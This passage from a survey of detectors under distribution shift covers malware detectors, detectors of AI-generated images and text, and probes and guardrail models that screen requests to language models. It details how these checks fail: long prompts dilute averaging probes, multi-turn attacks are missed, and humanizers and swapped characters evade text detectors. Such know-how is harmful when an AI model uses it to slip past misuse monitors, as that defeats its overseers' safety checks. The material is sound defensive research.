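The drift column is harder to interpret because the later files came from a different collection, which may differ in more than age, and their dates came from the unreliable compile timestamps. Scores also rose and fell between periods rather than declining steadily.

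### How quickly detectors decay

Drebin's nine months of good performance are one estimate of how long an Android detector lasts without retraining. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a steeper fall on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A decision-tree detector's F1 was 92% on apps from the training period, 40% on apps from the near future and 36% on later ones. The results varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 32 points for the near future.

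F1 makes the decay look worse than it is in one respect. The same detector's chance of scoring a random malicious app above a random benign one fell from 98% to 82%, and was 84% on the later apps. It still ranked apps fairly well, so adjusting the score at which it raises an alarm might recover some of the lost F1 without retraining.

Windows detectors seem to decay more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained one on three months of files from an earlier EMBER dataset and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Most of the decline came at the start of 2018, when the dataset's makers deliberately began including more evasive malware. A change in data collection can therefore look like a change in the malware in circulation.

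### What retraining restores

The usual response to drift is to label some recent files and retrain the detector. Kan and colleagues did this every month, choosing the apps the detector was least certain about. The table gives the AUT for F1.

| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in 48 months | Drebin, first 24 months | Drebin, 48 months | Neural network, 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
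| None | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first 1% of labels recovers almost half of the lost performance that full retraining would. Even with full retraining, Drebin scores below the 0.85 it reached on a random split. Labelling every file may also be impossible. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, or about 117,000 in four years.

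The experiment updated the detectors every month, so it doesn't show how long a single update would stay effective. It also gave them labels that a company might not have in time. VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, which is why Pendlebury and colleagues chose older apps. A company that retrained on the first scans of EMBER2024's challenge files would have taught its detector that those files were benign. The retraining results are therefore probably optimistic.

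A detector's recall on later files depends on which files are labelled for retraining, as well as how many. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared update methods on 1.5 million Windows files, starting with one month of training data and updating monthly. At a false positive rate of 1%, average recall was 56.6% without retraining and 86.7% when every file was labelled. When only 10% of files were labelled, recall was 84.8% if they were chosen by BADGE, a method that selects files that the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from each other, and 79.0% if they were chosen at random.

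One of the methods, CoreSet, comes close to maximising coverage directly by repeatedly picking the file furthest from those already chosen. It did worse than random choice at every budget. Its recall was 73.2% at a 10% budget and 55.7% at 1%, where it was slightly worse than no retraining. CoreSet probably did poorly because the most distant files are often oddities, so labelling one covers a new region where hardly any future files fall.

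Training the detector on its own labels for new files also made it worse, cutting recall to 52% or less. Self-training had worked well on CIFAR-10, where the extra pictures came from the same source as the originals. Under drift, the detector most often mislabels the files it needs to learn from. Its labels did help once analysts had labelled 1% or 2% of the files. *ADAPT* (2025) recommends self-training as a stopgap, because users are exposed to new malware while analysts catch up.

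Another option is a system that doesn't learn from old malware. *Moirae* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to examine how an app behaves when it runs. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. But its recall dropped to about 77% on apps from 2021, partly because some malware doesn't do anything malicious while being observed. The comparison may also break the first rule, if the models behind the agents learned from text written after the test apps appeared.

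Retraining on recent files addresses drift, but there is little reason to expect it to stop deliberate evasion. MalConv scored 0.99 on files from its training period and 0.18 on altered files from the same period, so outdated training data doesn't explain the drop. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that existing methods for keeping detectors current don't consider this kind of attack.

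## Detectors of AI-generated images and text

Detectors of AI-generated images and text have the same basic problem as malware detectors, because each new generator may produce output unlike anything in a detector's training data. But researchers can run many generators themselves and make as many examples as they need with each, so they can vary the coverage of the training data directly and measure how a detector's accuracy changes.

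### What detectors learn

Many generators build an image by enlarging a smaller one, which creates regular relationships between neighbouring pixels. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that look for these relationships, and others that look for unusual proportions of fine and coarse detail. These traces differ between generators. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) points out that even how a generator's developers resized or compressed their training images can strongly affect detection. A detector can therefore miss a new generator's images even if it was trained on images from generators with a similar architecture.

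A detector can also rely on a spurious correlation. If the real photographs in its training set are JPEG files and the generated images aren't, the detector can tell them apart by recognising JPEG compression alone. Ding and colleagues prevent this by saving every image as a JPEG.

Some text detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

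$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. Generated text often has low perplexity because language models tend to pick likely words. Other text detectors are ordinary classifiers trained on human and generated text.

### From three generators to 3,333

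Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and made about 400 images with each. All the generators appear to be latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed representation of an image instead of from its pixels. Many are variants of a single model, Stable Diffusion.

To test the effect of diversity, they trained detectors on images from between 3 and 3,333 of these generators, keeping the total at 100,000 images. With 3,333 generators, only about 30 images came from each. They repeated every setting with ten random selections of generators.

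Detection improved steadily as the number of generators in the training data grew, and began to level off at around 1,000. It improved most on kinds of generator that were absent from training, such as GANs (an older design) and diffusion models that work directly on pixels. Adding more images from the same generators helped less. In a separate experiment, performance levelled off at about 27,000 training images, and detectors trained on 1,000 random generators beat those trained on 10 popular ones at every training-set size.

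The gains levelled off when all the generators were of one kind. Park and Owens also trained a detector on 19 hand-picked generators of several kinds. On images from commercial generators, it did about as well as a detector trained on all 4,763 latent diffusion models, even though it was trained on fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked better than training on either alone.

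They also compared detectors trained on different datasets, using images from 21 generators they kept out of their own training set. Average precision, the last column, doesn't depend on a detector's threshold.

| Training data | Generators | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN images (a detector from 2020) | 1 | 51.3% | 0.537 |
| GenImage | 8 | 81.8% | 0.912 |
| RED140 | 140 | 56.2% | 0.764 |
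| *Community Forensics* | 4,782 | 89.2% | 0.987 |

The number of generators alone is a poor measure of coverage, since GenImage's eight gave much better results than RED140's 140. GenImage includes Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which are probably more like the test generators than most of those in RED140. RED140 has a tenth as many images, but its 140,000 is still well above the number at which adding more stopped helping in Park and Owens's own data.

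The *Community Forensics* detector correctly labels 89% of the test images, although its training data has no images from the generators used in the test. Its coverage is therefore zero if coverage means having training images from the same generator. Grouping generators by kind would give a more useful measure of coverage, though nobody can be sure in advance which kinds leave similar traces. Park and Owens still consider the error rates too high for many critical uses, and they don't intend people to deploy detectors trained on their dataset.

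### Deepfakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5. The first three columns of results are averages over three open-source detectors for each medium. Chandra and colleagues retrained detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

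| Medium | Earlier benchmarks | *Deepfake-Eval-2024* | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their results for the individual video detectors imply a drop of about 41%. These percentages understate the failure, because a detector that falls 50% from a perfect AUC of 1.0 does no better than chance.

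Part of the drop probably comes from how the items were selected. People often submitted media because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the collection is harder to classify than a random sample of posts. It's a good test of a fact-checker's tool, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on social network posts in general.

Retraining helped audio detectors most and image detectors least, perhaps because there were so few images. The best retrained video detector reached an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the best commercial one, but was less accurate (75% against 78%). Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial detectors may do better mainly because of better training data. The audio result is biased in favour of commercial detectors, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

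No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Chandra and colleagues treat 90% as a lower bound on the accuracy of human analysts, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But the labellers could search for a video's original source, while the detectors received only the file.

Before retraining, two video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining cut this gap to 5%, but the gap for videos in which something other than a face had been altered grew from 17% to 35%. The detectors are built on the assumption that any manipulation involves faces, so a few more examples may not be enough to fix this. Retrained audio detectors were also 18% less accurate on clips with background music. Makers of deepfakes often add music already, and anyone who wants to evade a detector can do the same.

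### Images from the newest generators

Ding and colleagues tested 15 published image detectors on 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, and most detectors labelled nearly everything as real. Changing the threshold would have helped little, since no detector had an average precision above 0.6. The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images, half of them from the same 26 generators, and tested them again on new images from those generators and on two other recent datasets. They also trained a small new network, MAFDNet.

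| Detector | *AIGI-26*, as published | *AIGI-26*, retrained | DailyBench, retrained | Treasure-37, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A detector from 2020 gained 32 points from new training data alone, so old data was a bigger problem than old design. But the improvement carried over poorly to the other datasets. Before retraining, LTD missed almost all the fake images in *AIGI-26* and accepted almost all the real ones. After retraining, it caught 94% of the fake images in DailyBench but also labelled 90% of the real ones as fake. The training set's real images all came from one web collection, so poor coverage of real photographs may have been as much of a problem as poor coverage of generators.

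Detectors don't always become useless so quickly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports the AUC of five detectors, all trained on the same dataset, for 33 generators. The best detector averaged 0.961 on all 33 and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. The largest decline among the five was about 6 points. December 2024 is when the dataset used to choose the final version of each detector was released, so the cutoff doesn't establish which generators were missing from training. These AUCs also don't show whether one threshold would work for every generator, which users need.

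### Text from unfamiliar language models

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, tested 12 text detectors on more than six million texts generated by 11 language models. The texts covered eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, although they couldn't get one detector's rate that low.

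The table shows the share of generated texts that each of four detectors caught. The last column is for texts in which some letters have been replaced with near-identical characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е".

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral | MPT | All 11 models | All, with letters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), trained on GPT-2 text | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 21.3% |
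| Binoculars, based on perplexity | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 45.2% | 79.6% | 37.7% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| Originality.ai | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 58.1% | 85.0% | 9.3% |

The RoBERTa detector did best on the model it was trained on. Binoculars looks for predictable text, so it will struggle with a model whose text is less predictable than a person's. In *RAID*, human texts had an average perplexity of 9.1 as measured by a small LLaMA model, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT's texts and 14.0 for MPT's.

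Detection depends on a generator's settings as well as on the model. A repetition penalty, which makes a language model less likely to reuse words, cut detection by up to 38 points. On news articles, the detector Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text written with the most predictable settings but only 0.1% of Mistral texts written with random sampling and a repetition penalty. Measuring coverage only by generator would miss this, because one generator can produce very different text under different settings.

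A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of writing. RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its reviews.

Some alterations made detection easier. Paraphrasing raised the RoBERTa detector's score by 16 points, probably because the paraphrasing model came from the same period as GPT-2 and made the text more like the detector's training data. Dugan and colleagues gave their adversary only one attempt and no knowledge of the detector. An adversary who could try several alterations would probably find one that works, since every detector in the table except GPTZero lost more than 35 points when letters were replaced.

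### A detector with almost no errors

Jabarian and Imas (2025) provide the strongest counterexample in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: novels, résumés, news articles, blogs, and product and restaurant reviews. They then had four recent language models write texts on the same topics and at similar lengths. At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model. The paper also reports lower error rates, but those use thresholds chosen for each kind of writing on the test texts themselves.

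Jabarian and Imas also put the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts for any combination of model and kind of writing, while GPTZero usually missed about half or more. Rewriting can also damage the content. In one example in the paper, StealthGPT turned a defeat in a state senate vote into a "court loss".

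The false positive rate has also been low on other human texts. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, so its true rate on such pages is very likely below 0.03%. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The research group Epoch AI found none from either detector on 495 passages by well-known authors. But as with malware, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the text being checked is AI-written.

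Detectors have performed less well against attempts to evade them. Epoch AI showed language models five passages by an author and asked them for a new piece in the same style. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts or write new ones, then ran the output through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed.

| AI text | Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
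|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Jabarian and Imas | 1–3% | 0–3% | 3–37% |
| Simple prompt | Epoch AI | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Rewritten by StealthGPT | Jabarian and Imas | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| Imitating an author | Epoch AI | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Rewritten by Undetectable AI | Karr and colleagues | 97–99% | 96% | not tested |

Pangram's resistance to StealthGPT doesn't extend to every humanizer. The tests used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of writing, so the choice of humanizer may not explain the whole difference. AI-generated scientific writing seems especially hard to detect. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of imitated scientific passages but only 1% of imitated fiction, and Jabarian and Imas's sample included no scientific writing. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning. The newer version of Pangram in *IdeaLens*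 still caught 94.9% of texts from one collection of humanized writing, so the output of some humanizers remains detectable.

Jabarian and Imas also left out text that people and AI write together. When Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of the 2013–15 abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Whether these are errors depends on what a school or publisher allows. More training data can't settle that, because someone must first decide how to label edited text.

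### Writers whom detectors misjudge

A low average false positive rate can hide a high one for a particular group. In a well-known experiment, Liang and others (2023) tested seven detectors on English essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL language test and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on the eighth-graders' essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also describes this experiment.

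Word choice seems to have been a major cause of the misclassifications. The detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT replaced their words with ones a native speaker might use, and more American essays after it simplified their words. The misclassified TOEFL essays had low perplexity, so the detectors were apparently treating a limited vocabulary as a sign of AI.

Newer work suggests that the problem depends on the language and the length of the text. *Different Time, Different Language*, a 2026 study of Czech, found that non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than those of native speakers, the reverse of the English result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites Turnitin's test of its own detector, in which non-native English writers had a significantly higher false positive rate only in texts of under 300 words. Many school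 answers and job applications are that short.

Detector makers can close some of these gaps by adding the kinds of human writing that the training set lacks. According to Epoch AI, Pangram attributes its low false positive rate to repeated "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector mistakes for AI text and adding them to the training set. Covering human writing is easier than covering AI text, because plenty of human writing exists from before 2022 and its authors weren't trying to evade detection.

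Gaps can remain even in common kinds of writing. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction but only 1% of the blogs and scientific papers. It had flagged almost none of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's sample, but those all came from novels published before 2000. Results also vary between products. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram rated every article 0% AI, while Sidekicker rated every one at least 71% AI.

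A user can also create false positives by overinterpreting a detector's output. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

A high flag rate in a group can reflect greater use of AI rather than detector error. Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram flagged no abstracts in either field from 2013 to 2015, so theologians' greater use of AI could also explain the difference.

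Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues don't report separate results for non-native writers. If 20 of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human texts came from a group whose writing Pangram wrongly flags 5% of the time, there would still be a 36% chance that it flagged none of them.

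## Classifiers that screen requests to language models

Companies that run language models use classifiers to detect requests for help with crimes such as breaking into computer systems. As with malware, harmful inputs are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Cyber misuse is especially hard to detect because harmful requests look much like legitimate requests from programmers and security staff.

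Checking every prompt with a second language model may double the cost of the service. A probe costs far less because it is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model already computes while processing a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since put such probes into use in Gemini products.

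### Short prompts in training, long prompts in testing

The training data consisted mainly of short prompts, and the short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It also included some multi-turn conversations, in which a user's intention may become clear only after several messages, but only 41 of these were harmful. It contained no long prompts, while those in the test set combine a short request with a large amount of code. The harmless long prompts in the test set average more than 900,000 tokens.

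The table shows the error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts by following written instructions. The error rate is the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged or the share of harmful prompts missed.

| Prompts | In the usual training data? | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-maximum probe | Attention probe, long prompts added to training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
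|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short, ordinary | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmless, short, about security | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless, multi-turn, about security | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Harmless, long, ordinary | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmful, short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Harmful, multi-turn | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
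| Harmful, long | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |

Some of these differences are based on very few examples. The figures for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so 3.3% and 11.5% probably represent two and seven conversations out of 61.

The "Yes" rows also involve some distribution shift. For example, the ordinary short prompts in training came partly from one Google product, while those in testing were coding requests from another. The status of the long prompts is less clear than the table suggests. According to the main text, they were not used to choose probes or thresholds, but an appendix lists some of them among the validation data used for those choices.

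### Averages and maxima

The averaging probe gives each token a score, $w\cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's activations and $w$ is a list of learned weights. It then averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j .$$

Suppose the probe scores each token in a 200-token harmful passage 5 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. A 400-token prompt containing the passage averages 2, so the probe flags it. A 900,000-token prompt containing the passage averages −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt, so the probe doesn't flag it.

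The attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. The benefit is limited because small weights on hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can add up to more than the weight on the harmful passage.

Taking the maximum removes the dilution, since the highest token score in the example is 5 however long the prompt is. But every additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One probe that used the maximum over single tokens missed no harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

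The rolling-maximum probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens,

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its weight, and then takes the highest $\bar v_t$ in the prompt. Text outside the window can't dilute a harmful passage, and one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm on its own.

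### Architecture or training data?

Changing either the architecture or the training data was enough to fix the problem with long prompts. The rolling maximum architecture cut the share of missed attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long prompts in training. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

The architecture could replace data here because the designers knew what the classifier should ignore. A harmful passage is just as harmful no matter how much code surrounds it. The network that ignores rotation in Gal and Smith's example works for the same reason.

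Multi-turn conversations have no such simple rule, because each message may be harmless by itself. The rolling-maximum probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. Another probe missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. They provide less evidence about data, because adding long prompts is the only change to the training data they report in detail. They don't compare probes trained with and without multi-turn conversations, and 41 harmful examples may be too few.

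*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a later probe trained on far more data, with over a million labelled passages from long records of AI agents at work. The probe updates a running summary at each token instead of averaging. At thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation records, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages in records held out from training, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, and held-out records are weak evidence about kinds of activity that the developers never collected.

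A single overall score can hide a gap in coverage. Kramár and colleagues ranked classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack. When they also tried a ratio of fifty to one, the attention probe ranked third of 15 classifiers, although it missed 92% of harmful long prompts.

Broader coverage did not much reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who can keep looking for unusual inputs that the classifier handles badly.

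### Passing uncertain prompts to a larger model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If the probe's score is at or below $\tau_1$, the system accepts the prompt, and if it is at or above $\tau_2$, the system flags it. The language model decides the cases in between. If the probe costs $c$ per prompt, the language model costs $C$, and a share $q$ of prompts falls between the thresholds, the average cost is

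$$c+qC.$$

Since $c$ is less than a ten-thousandth of $C$, nearly all the cost depends on $q$.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. They give $q$ at the most accurate setting as 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same to check, these values would mean about 1/12 and 1/33 of Flash's cost, so the figure of one fiftieth may refer to a cheaper setting. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

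A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts because they make different mistakes. Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the rolling-maximum probe but flagged twice as many harmless short questions about security. But the language model can only correct errors on prompts that reach it. In the example above, the averaging probe gives a long harmful prompt nearly the same score as a harmless one, so a cascade built on that probe would probably accept the prompt without sending it to the language model.

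Thresholds chosen on familiar data may also send the wrong number of prompts to the larger model. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, chose a confidence threshold at which their classifier would decide at least 80% of development cases by itself. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules, it decided only 34% to 42%. A system planned around passing on at most 20% of cases would have to pass on about 60%, roughly tripling its cost. Training the classifier to avoid overconfidence raised the share it decided to between 73% and 78%, but those decisions were less accurate. (Some methods for abstaining guarantee an error rate under stated assumptions, which a plain cascade doesn't.)

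Updating the monitored model changes the activations that each prompt produces, so a probe can face a distribution shift even when users' prompts stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that such updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold but hardly changed the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. A developer who monitored only the ranking would miss most of these failures. Resetting the threshold using known harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

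### Public and newly written prompts

Guardrail models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new ones. The drop for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points.

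About 800 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that labels nearly everything safe will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it treats each kind of prompt the same way in both sets. The last two columns of the table remove this effect. They are calculated from Young's overall accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, and are ranges because Young doesn't give separate results for the ten harmless new prompts.

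| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

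The change in proportions can account for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop and all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop, since LlamaGuard was about equally poor at detecting harmful prompts in both sets. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy on harmful prompts alone fell by more than 50 points.

The size of the new set doesn't explain that fall either. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 prompts, which is larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop but far smaller than Qwen3Guard's. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this margin is accurate only if the prompts are independent random draws. More than half of them belong to two categories, and a guardrail that fails on one prompt in a category is likely to fail on similar ones.

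Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that the two whose accuracy dropped least may be better choices against new attacks. These two were the most accurate on the new prompts, but their accuracy was only about 50%, no better than random guessing. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also answered the prompt in 11% of cases instead of classifying it.

Young considers two main explanations for Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy. One is contamination: the public test prompts, or close copies, were in the training data. The other is overfitting to the style of public prompts, which would lower accuracy on new prompts even if no test prompt had leaked. The experiment can't distinguish them. The new prompts were also less openly harmful than many of the public ones, so they may be harder to classify. A better test for contamination would be to repeat the procedure behind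 a public dataset, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, and write new prompts of the same kind. If accuracy didn't drop on those, contamination would be an unlikely cause.

Some errors may be disagreements about labels. Young's examples of borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and many developers would want a model to answer it. Guardrails can be trained under different definitions of harm, and adding examples labelled under one definition won't make a guardrail follow another.

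### Topics left out of training

A more controlled test removes a known part of the training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small guardrail on WildGuardMix, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, then retrained it after removing all prompts about four randomly chosen topics. The table shows its F1 score, out of 100, on each topic.

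| Topic | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guardrail held up on three of the four topics. As with new malware families, a missing category may still be covered if the remaining data contains similar examples. For example, WildGuardMix has a separate category for harm caused by spreading misinformation, which stayed in the training set when the researchers removed disinformation campaigns. Copyright requests may have less in common with the other topics. If the scores are for harmful prompts only, precision is 100%, and the fall in F1 means the share of copyright violations detected dropped from about 77% to 45%.

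This result is consistent with Young's because the two studies changed different things. Islam and Surdeanu removed topics but kept the same source of prompts, while Young used a new source. Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail also did worse when they changed the source. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version scored 78.6 after training on ToxicChat but 61.7 after training on WildGuardMix.

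Overlap between public datasets can make such tests too easy. Islam and Surdeanu found that about 10% of the test prompts in another dataset, AEGIS2.0, had nearly the same set of words as some training prompt in WildGuardMix. Almost none of WildGuardMix's test prompts matched AEGIS2.0's training prompts in this way. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a stricter design that leaves out one whole dataset at a time and also checks for near-duplicates. Of the 17 datasets in this test (two of the paper's 18 are merged), six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Under an ordinary random split, a classifier could therefore get many prompts right just by recognising which dataset they came from.

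### Uneven coverage of rules and formats

Guardrails can also perform very differently across subjects. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them in *POLY-GUARD*, using prompts based on the rules of eight domains, including finance, law and education. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on prompts based on the EU AI Act. It did better than the older LlamaGuard 2 on social media messages (62.1 against 49.7) but worse on finance (58.5 against 64.6). Some low scores may reflect rules that a guardrail's developers never intended it to enforce.

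The format of an input also affects a classifier's accuracy. Pham and colleagues started with a small version of Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on prompts and responses. It had an F1 of only 9.8 on ATBench, a set of records of AI agents using tools. A version with nearly seven times as many parameters scored lower, at 8.3.

They then had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent records. Ordinary training on these examples raised the small guardrail's F1 on ATBench to 46.7, even though ATBench uses a different record format. Their full method, which also trains the guardrail to represent different versions of the same case similarly, reached 66.4. Average performance on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. Leaving out the single-agent records lowered the ATBench score by only 4 points, probably because records of several agents working together remained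 in the training data.

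## Classifiers that decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs

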